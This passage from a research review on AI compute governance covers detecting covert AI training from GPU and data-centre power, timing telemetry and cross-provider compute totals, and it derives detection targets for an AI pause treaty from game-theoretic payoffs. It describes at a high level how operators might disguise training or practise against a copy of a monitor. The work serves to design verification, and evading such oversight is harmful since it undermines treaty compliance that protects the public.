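*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of training or of attempts to disguise it. The operator declares what its chips will do, and the inspector records the current while they do it. A program then flags anything that does not resemble this reference recording. An evader has to imitate the declared work closely, which should be harder than looking unlike training.

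On one GPU, the program flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows of hidden training, across five kinds of disguise. In a separate test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A conventional classifier also detected all 188, so this test does not show that the program detects more. All the episodes used the same general type of disguise, and nobody adjusted the disguise to defeat the program.

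A single false alarm is also weak evidence of the long-run rate. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for one event in 8.8 hours runs from about one alarm every two weeks to more than one every two hours. An inspector responsible for thousands of chips would need a much more precise estimate.

The method's weak point is its reference recording. If the inspector accidentally leaves out one kind of declared work, the monitor may raise constant alarms during that work, which reveals the mistake. Other faults do not trigger such alarms. With one badly assembled reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. Kimpson could expose this fault by running known training and checking that the monitor flagged it. The same check did not expose every form of deliberate corruption, so the inspector must also control the recording process.

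An inspector might instead place one meter on the power supply of a whole data centre. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulate this approach in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, about once a second, so the total power draw rises and falls at the same pace. The detector looks for this rhythm and tracks it if it speeds up or slows down.

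The simulated operator knows the detector, its threshold and the type of meter, as a party to a treaty might. The study gives detection rates at fixed false-alarm rates, which makes its results easier to use in the deterrence condition than Rahman and Tajdari's. The system detected undisguised training in at least 96 percent of five-minute windows and raised false alarms in 1 percent of windows of permitted work. Only an extreme form of one of the eight types of disguise evaded the detector, hiding the training in up to 73 percent of windows.

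Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. Kimpson and colleagues set a separate standard for the whole day because accusing after any single flagged window would lead to a false accusation on 94 percent of days if errors were independent.

In small training experiments, the successful disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computation to produce an equally good model. If large models behave the same way, a violator would need about two to four times as much computing power and would still face an 87 percent chance of detection in a day.

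These figures are promising, but they come from a simulated data centre. Kimpson and colleagues based the simulated power use of training on an earlier model and constructed the pattern of inference themselves. A real data centre may have equipment or permitted workloads with a rhythm similar to that of training, which would cause false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues also tested each disguise separately and considered only training in which the chips work in step.

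### Chips that the inspector cannot trust

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, consider an operator that may have modified both the GPU and the computer that controls it. The inspector sends calculations to the GPU and times the answers. A GPU busy with other work answers more slowly.

In one version, the inspector stores a large block of random data in the GPU's fast memory and asks questions about it at unpredictable times. A large AI model needs the same memory, so an operator that runs one may have to move the block elsewhere. On an Nvidia H100, moving a 60-gigabyte block delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which made it easy to tell that the block had been moved.

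Such a delay shows that something else is using the chip or its memory, but not whether that work is training or inference. The method is therefore better suited to an agreement that requires certain chips to stay idle than to one that permits inference. Monfared and colleagues do not claim that it withstands every attack. They set no formal thresholds and do not measure how often the method would miss a violation or raise a false alarm, so they provide no estimate of p_D or p_F. Rahman and Tajdari do have error rates, but they need trustworthy readings, which Monfared and colleagues can do without.

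### Training split across providers

A developer could also divide a large training run among several cloud companies to keep each part below the reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose detecting this by adding up the parts. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs. These companies would have to verify their customers' identities, record how much computing each job uses, and share this information with each other or a regulator.

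Each company first checks whether a job exceeds thresholds for total computation, computation per second, and the speed of the connections between its machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds only some counts as potential training. The system then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs if they follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. The regulator investigates if the total computation exceeds the legal limit, or if the combined computation per second is high enough to train a leading model within a few years.

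For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest examining any job above 10^24, so that the system can recognise a run split into as many as 100 equal parts. They assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, and consider the system a success if evading it stretches training to three years or more, because the model would then be out of date.

Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can add activity to a job but cannot reduce the computation that training requires. Simple thresholds therefore miss little training, but they flag some permitted work. For example, a large commercial inference service would exceed the first threshold and count as potential training. Seferis and Fist accept this because they consider unnecessary inspections much less harmful than a missed training run, and they expect few companies to be affected. That is reasonable if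 inspections can quickly clear companies doing permitted work.

A classifier could reduce these false alarms, but the total would then omit the parts of a run that it missed. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a detection rate of 59 percent against the most successful disguise that did not rely on knowledge of the classifier. If each company recognised only that share of the parts of a disguised run, a developer could use about 1.7 times the permitted computation before the recognised parts reached the limit. If each company recognised 43 percent, the developer could use 2.3 times as much. Regulators could compensate by lowering the limit for the recognised total, but they would then investigate more developers that had obeyed the law.

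Seferis and Fist present an argument and two algorithms but no measured error rates. The one failure case they identify for their method is training in which the separate parts hardly need to communicate. They consider this unlikely for the largest models, partly because the experiments they cite used models with at most a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

Later evidence counts somewhat against them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and warns that large training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade. It remains unclear whether such distributed training can keep up with the leading models.

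Getting companies to share information is another difficulty. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that monitoring the volume and destination of data might reveal parts of the same run, but that this would be difficult if cloud companies do not share their records, and that developers could probably mask their communication. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that such sharing is only partly in place and that the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to coordinate their rules. A developer could keep part of its training out of the total if it could use a provider outside the arrangement.

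## Setting an accuracy target for a workload classifier

A classifier that detects 43 percent of disguised training may be good enough for one agreement but useless for another. Designers of a monitoring system should therefore work out the detection probability they need before looking at what classifiers achieve.

### How much detection a pause needs

Gan considers two rival countries that agree to stop developing more capable AI while continuing safety research. One is six months ahead of the other. Either could secretly resume development. If monitoring reveals this in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the two race. If monitoring reveals it too late or not at all, the violator gains a decisive advantage.

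Gan derives the payoffs from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out and takes all of it. The risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

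| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances undetected | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

In the deterrence condition, V is then 3.2 and C is 2.5. D is 1.0, because a detected violation leads to a race. The model has no false alarms, so p_F is 0 and the condition becomes

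p_D(3.2 − 1.0) > 3.2 − 2.5,

or p_D > 0.318. A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a violation. The running example (V = 10, C = 6, D = 0, F = −2) requires 40 percent without false alarms, because the violator's gain there is larger compared with what it loses by getting caught.

The penalty in this model is a race, so the threat is credible only if the other country would rather race than wait. With these payoffs it would, since racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. But if the risk of catastrophe in a race were above 53 percent instead of 40, waiting would be worth more, and no amount of monitoring would deter a violator.

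In Gan's separate simulation of AI development, a race that begins when the pause would have begun carries an 80 percent risk. At that level of risk, the leader would not respond to a violation early in the pause. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the leader's threat to respond becomes credible after 6.1 months. With the monitoring costs described below, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

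### Monitoring costs and the shrinking response window

If the follower violates the treaty, the response window is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart. Gan sets this window at 12 months at the start of the pause, although the follower is only six months behind. Most of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes.

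If monitoring produces m findings per month on average while a violation continues, the chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is

p_D = 1 − e^(−mw).

With a 12-month window, a 32 percent chance of detection requires m = 0.032, or about a 3 percent chance each month. The average wait for a finding would be 31 months, more than twice the window, but the violator would still do better by complying.

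The window shrinks because both countries keep adding AI chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The follower remains just as far behind in capability, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips, so it catches up sooner. Each country pays 27m for monitoring, whether or not it complies.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Monthly chance of detection needed | Cost of monitoring | Value of cooperation after that cost | p_D if monitoring stays at its initial level |
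|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 3.1% | 0.86 | 1.64 | 32% |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 3.7% | 1.01 | 1.49 | 28% |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 4.4% | 1.20 | 1.30 | 24% |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 5.3% | 1.46 | 1.04 | 20% |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 6.5% | 1.80 | 0.70 | 17% |

The required p_D stays at 32 percent, but the monitoring needed to reach it doubles within two years. Without an agreement the countries would race, which is worth 1.0 to each, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. Cooperation therefore becomes unworkable once the window is shorter than 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9. Halving the price of monitoring postpones this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

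Slow decisions also shorten the agreement. If the leader needs a month to restart after a finding, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. With a two-month delay, it moves to month 10.9. An inspector that takes a month to confirm an alarm has the same effect as a one-month restart delay. A classifier that answers within seconds therefore helps little if governments then take half a year to agree on the result.

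These dates depend on Gan's definition of a decisive advantage, which the follower gains by overtaking the paused leader. Yet in the simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36-month pause still reaches the final stage of development first, so overtaking matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead. If it can, an agreement between more equal rivals is harder to sustain. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

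### Deterrence targets and assurance targets

At the deterrence threshold, a country that broke out anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. That is dangerous only if Gan's payoff estimates are wrong or the country is what Weissenberger calls a certain violator, one that will cheat regardless. Otherwise, the country has no reason to try. A government worried about either possibility can set an assurance target, which limits the chance of successful cheating whatever the violator's motives.

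To hold the success rate of an attempted breakout to β, the monitoring system needs

m = ln(1/β) / w.

For β = 5 percent, ln(1/β) is 3.00, compared with 0.383 at the deterrence threshold. Assurance at this level therefore takes about 7.8 times as much monitoring. In the first year of the pause, the system would need a monthly chance of 22 percent, instead of 3 percent, of finding the secret programme.

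In Gan's example, monitoring on that scale would cost each country 6.7, more than the whole value of cooperation. The price would have to fall by more than three-quarters before either country would join. At the original price, they would pay for at most a 49 percent chance of detection at the start of the pause.

Under Gan's payoffs, such high assurance also costs far more than it is worth. A timely finding raises the victim's payoff from 0.6 to 1.0, so raising p_D from 32 to 95 percent is worth at most 0.25, even to a country that is certain its rival will cheat. The extra monitoring costs 5.9. A government that insists on 95 percent must believe that a rival's breakout would be far worse than Gan assumes. Many governments probably do, and they should then use a lower payoff for the victim when they decide whether to sign.

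An assurance target can also account for how likely the other side is to cheat. If q is the chance that it cheats despite the monitoring, the chance of successful cheating is q(1 − p_D). A government that puts q at 10 percent and tolerates a 1 percent chance of successful cheating needs 90 percent detection. If it puts q at 2 percent, 50 percent detection is enough.

Confidence in compliance differs from the detection probability, p_D. Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspector might accept 90 percent confidence in each claim it verifies. Ignoring false alarms, an inspector that initially thinks a violation is 50 percent likely needs a p_D of 89 percent to be that confident when no alarm occurs. An inspector that initially thinks a violation is 10 percent likely is already 90 percent confident without monitoring. A treaty that specified only "90 percent confidence" would therefore leave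 the required p_D undefined.

### False alarms that start a race

Gan assumes that every finding is true, and lists false findings among the complications left for a richer model. Suppose that a false alarm also starts a race. F is then 1.0, the same as D, and the deterrence condition becomes

p_D > 0.318 + 0.682p_F.

With a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the required p_D rises from 32 to 39 percent. If false alarms happen to violators as often as to compliant states, the chance of real detection can stay at 32 percent. A violator then faces a 10 percent chance of a false alarm and, in the other 90 percent of cases, a 32 percent chance of real detection, for a total of about 39 percent.

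False alarms do more damage to the case for joining. Both countries are under inspection, and an alarm about either one starts a race. If each faces a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the pause has an 81 percent chance of surviving. The gain from cooperating, before the cost of monitoring, then falls from 1.5 to about 1.2. In Gan's example, this moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to about month 12.

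A race that begins late in the pause could also be worse than one that begins early. Aarne and Petrie point out that an agreement based only on verification leaves both sides with large amounts of unrestricted computing power, which they can redirect to forbidden work at once if the agreement collapses. F may therefore fall as chips accumulate.

An inquiry after the alarm and before the race starts would reduce the harm. If the inquiry clears a compliant country at a loss of 0.3, F is 2.2 and the requirement drops to 0.318 + 0.136p_F. Baker and colleagues describe a sequence of increasingly drastic steps for responding to ambiguous evidence. The inspector first asks for clarification, then concentrates inspections on the suspicious site, and then uses more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it can demand that the operator switch off some or all of its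 AI chips during the investigation.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why the parties need to agree on such steps in advance. A mismatch in the data may come from cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the inspector's software. An inspector that treats every fault as cheating will soon destroy the agreement. But if a violator can pass off detected violations as malfunctions, deterrence weakens. An inquiry that wrongly accepted this excuse for a quarter of detected violations would reduce detection from 43 percent to 32 percent.

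Cankaya proposes testing the system before deployment to learn what typically causes false alarms. Each investigation should then end with a finding of either technical error or malice. This requirement is easier to write into a treaty than to carry out, and Cankaya leaves the procedure as an open question.

### Steps for setting the target

The parties can set a target for a workload classifier in six steps:

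1. Decide what counts as one violation, and use that unit for both error rates.
2. Agree on a range for each payoff.
3. Choose a deterrence target, an assurance target or both.
4. Calculate the required p_D from the payoffs and the expected p_F.
5. Compare it with the detection rate for the most successful disguise anyone has found.
6. Add up the false alarms over all readings and sites, and repeat the calculation if the total is not the p_F assumed earlier.

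A limit on large training runs applies most naturally to a whole training effort. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI development as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. A classifier that judges 30-second readings, such as Rahman and Tajdari's, would judge about 259 million readings from 1,000 chips in 90 days. A government needs to know whether the chips together trained a forbidden model, not whether any single reading came from training.

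The IAEA likewise assesses the material unaccounted for over a defined area and the whole period between two inventories. Its rules relate the size of the area to how accurately inspectors can balance the accounts there.

A large unit can make detection easier, because a violator has to avoid discovery many times. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if someone tampers with a batch of 1,000 chips, a thorough check of a random 1 in 1,000 finished chips has a 63 percent chance of including at least one from that batch. Any particular chip has a 0.1 percent chance of being checked. The probability of detecting the tampering is 63 percent only if the check always reveals it.

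### A worked example

Suppose the parties want a deterrence target and start with the running payoffs. They expect a false-alarm probability of 3.06 percent, the rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured for permitted work. The required detection probability is

0.4 + 0.8 × 0.0306 = 0.424.

In the study, the lowest average detection rate for an unforeseen disguise is 42.6 percent, for an evader that had studied an earlier version of the classifier. The lowest rate for evaders without that knowledge is 59.1 percent. The table compares both rates with the required rate for several sets of payoffs. The last two rows assume that a false alarm starts a race.

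| Payoffs | p_D needed at p_F = 3.06% | Is 42.6% enough? | Is 59.1% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 10, C = 6, D = 0, F = −2 | 42.4% | Barely | Yes |
| Same, but V = 14 | 58.9% | No | Barely |
| Same, but D = 3 | 60.6% | No | No |
| Same, but V = 14 and D = 3 | 75.0% | No | No |
| Gan | 33.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Aarne and Petrie | 53.3% | No | Yes |

The range of plausible payoffs matters more here than small improvements in the classifier. Increasing V from 10 to 14 raises the requirement by 16 percentage points, which puts it far above the 42.6 percent rate.

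Aarne and Petrie's figure is probably too low. They assign a value of 0 both to losing the race and to a catastrophe that destroys both sides, but admit that states would probably prefer defeat by other humans to destruction by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead, getting caught would hurt a violator less, and the detection probability required if there are no false alarms would rise from 52 to 65 percent.

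The first row doesn't show that the classifier meets the target, because the two measured rates come from different tests of differently trained classifiers. If the classifier that detected 42.6 percent of disguised training flagged 4 percent of permitted work instead of 3.06 percent, the required detection rate would be 43.2 percent and the classifier would miss the target. A proper test would run one classifier at one threshold on both disguised training and permitted work.

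The 42.6 percent is also an average over three variants of the disguise. A violator would choose the variant with the lowest detection rate, which may be well below the average. Against the version of the classifier that the evader had studied, detection fell as low as 6 percent. At that rate and the same p_F, the system deters only if V is below about 6.1, which is barely more than the 6 that undisturbed compliance is worth.

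The parties could lower the alarm threshold to detect more violations. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false alarms to catch every run. The parties would need the detection curve for the hardest disguise to check whether a lower threshold would strengthen deterrence, but the study reports only single points.

### From readings to accusations

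The calculation so far treats 3.06 percent as the false-alarm probability for a whole training effort, but it is the rate for a single reading. If an inspector made an accusation after any flagged reading, and errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 readings would be

1 − 0.9694^100 = 95.5 percent.

One chip produces 100 readings in 50 minutes. With the payoffs in the running example, deterrence is impossible once the false-alarm probability exceeds 75 percent, and a single chip's cumulative probability would pass that threshold after 45 readings, or about 22 minutes. To keep the total false-alarm probability at 3.06 percent for 1,000 chips over 90 days, the classifier could raise a false alarm on only about one in 8 billion readings.

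The inspector therefore has to combine readings before it accuses anyone. This would be easy if errors were independent across readings. The classifier would flag 3.06 percent of readings from permitted work and 42.6 percent from the violation disguised in the way that is hardest to detect. An inspector that accused only when more than a fifth of a chip's readings in a day were flagged would practically never make a false accusation or miss a violation.

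In practice, a classifier's errors tend to cluster within a run. A scientific program that resembles training at noon will still resemble it at one o'clock, and a disguise that works once may work all day. The 42.6 percent average could mean that the classifier flags that share of the readings in every disguised run, in which case a rule based on a whole day of readings would catch nearly all of those runs. It could also mean that the classifier flags every reading in 42.6 percent of the runs and none in the rest, in which case combining readings would not help.

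The false-alarm rate has the same ambiguity. If 3.06 percent of permitted programs look like training all the time, a state that runs 50 different programs has a 79 percent chance that at least one triggers a persistent false alarm. Inspectors could clear each of these programs once and add it to a list of known exceptions, but violators would then try to imitate the listed programs.

Testers can avoid these problems by measuring both error rates for long periods instead of single readings. Kimpson and colleagues did this in a simulated data centre, where their detector caught at least 87 percent of disguised runs in a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If errors on different days are independent, a compliant data centre has an 8.6 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 90 days. The required detection rate is then 47 percent with the running payoffs and rises to 79 percent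 with V = 14 and D = 3. In the simulation, one day of monitoring meets both requirements.

With ten such data centres, the chance of at least one false alarm in 90 days rises to 59 percent, so the inspector would need a stricter daily threshold. Cankaya expects a full verification system to screen millions of workloads a day. Even if the inspector screened only one million a day, and one permitted workload in a million caused an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm each day would be 63 percent.

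### How many trials a target needs

Before the parties rely on a detection rate, they need enough trials to support it. Suppose they want 95 percent confidence that the system detects at least 90 percent of violations. If the true rate were 90 percent, the system would detect every violation in n independent trials with probability 0.9^n. That probability is 5.2 percent for 28 trials and 4.7 percent for 29, so the parties need 29 trials without a miss.

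| Detection rate to support with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 42.4% | 4 | 7 |
| 58.9% | 6 | 10 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

A deterrence target takes far fewer trials to verify than a high-assurance target. The parties should agree beforehand on the number of trials and the permitted number of misses. Otherwise, a side that dislikes the result could keep asking for more trials until it gets a different one. They should also expect good classifiers to fail the test sometimes. A classifier with a true detection rate of 95 percent has only a 23 percent chance of completing 29 trials without a miss.

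Testing for false alarms requires separate trials, using permitted work. To support a false-alarm probability below 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, the system must raise no alarms in 99 independent trials. These should include the kinds of work that the inspected data centres do.

Each trial should represent a whole training effort, which at full scale uses thousands of chips for months. Nobody will pay for 29 such trials, so testers will use smaller and shorter runs and will have to argue that the results carry over to full scale. Thousands of readings from one run cannot replace separate trials, because they all share the same disguise and the same permitted programs.

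Testing one disguise repeatedly has a similar limit. If the system catches the same disguise 29 times, the parties know that it catches that disguise at least 90 percent of the time, but they learn almost nothing about other disguises. Rahman and Tajdari's 421 disguised runs belong to 20 families, and the classifier detected five of those families less than 90 percent of the time when it had not been trained on them.

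A better design would give each trial to a different team and let it invent its own disguise. Twenty-nine detections would then support the claim that the system catches at least 90 percent of disguises from teams like these. But a state's own engineers may be more skilled, and they can choose which disguise to use. Cankaya warns that an attacker can practise on a copy of the monitoring system and attempt only what has proved reliable. Suppose each new disguise has an independent 10 percent chance of defeating the system. A state that develops 20 of them in secret has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that works. If it uses that one, p_D will be close to zero even though the trials were accurate.

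No number of trials can rule this out, because nobody can test a disguise that has not been invented yet. The inspector can still make secret practice less useful. In Cankaya's design, devices in the data centre record a cryptographic fingerprint of all data passing in and out of groups of AI servers. The operator keeps the data, and the inspector can later demand random samples and check that they match the fingerprints. Newer software can then examine old records, so a violator's disguise has to work against programs written after the records were made.

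Later checks count towards p_D only if they happen within the response window. In Gan's model, the violator keeps its payoff of 3.2 if the finding arrives after the follower has overtaken the leader. The inspector would therefore have to re-examine old records several times within each window, and more often as the window shrinks from 12 months towards 5.74.
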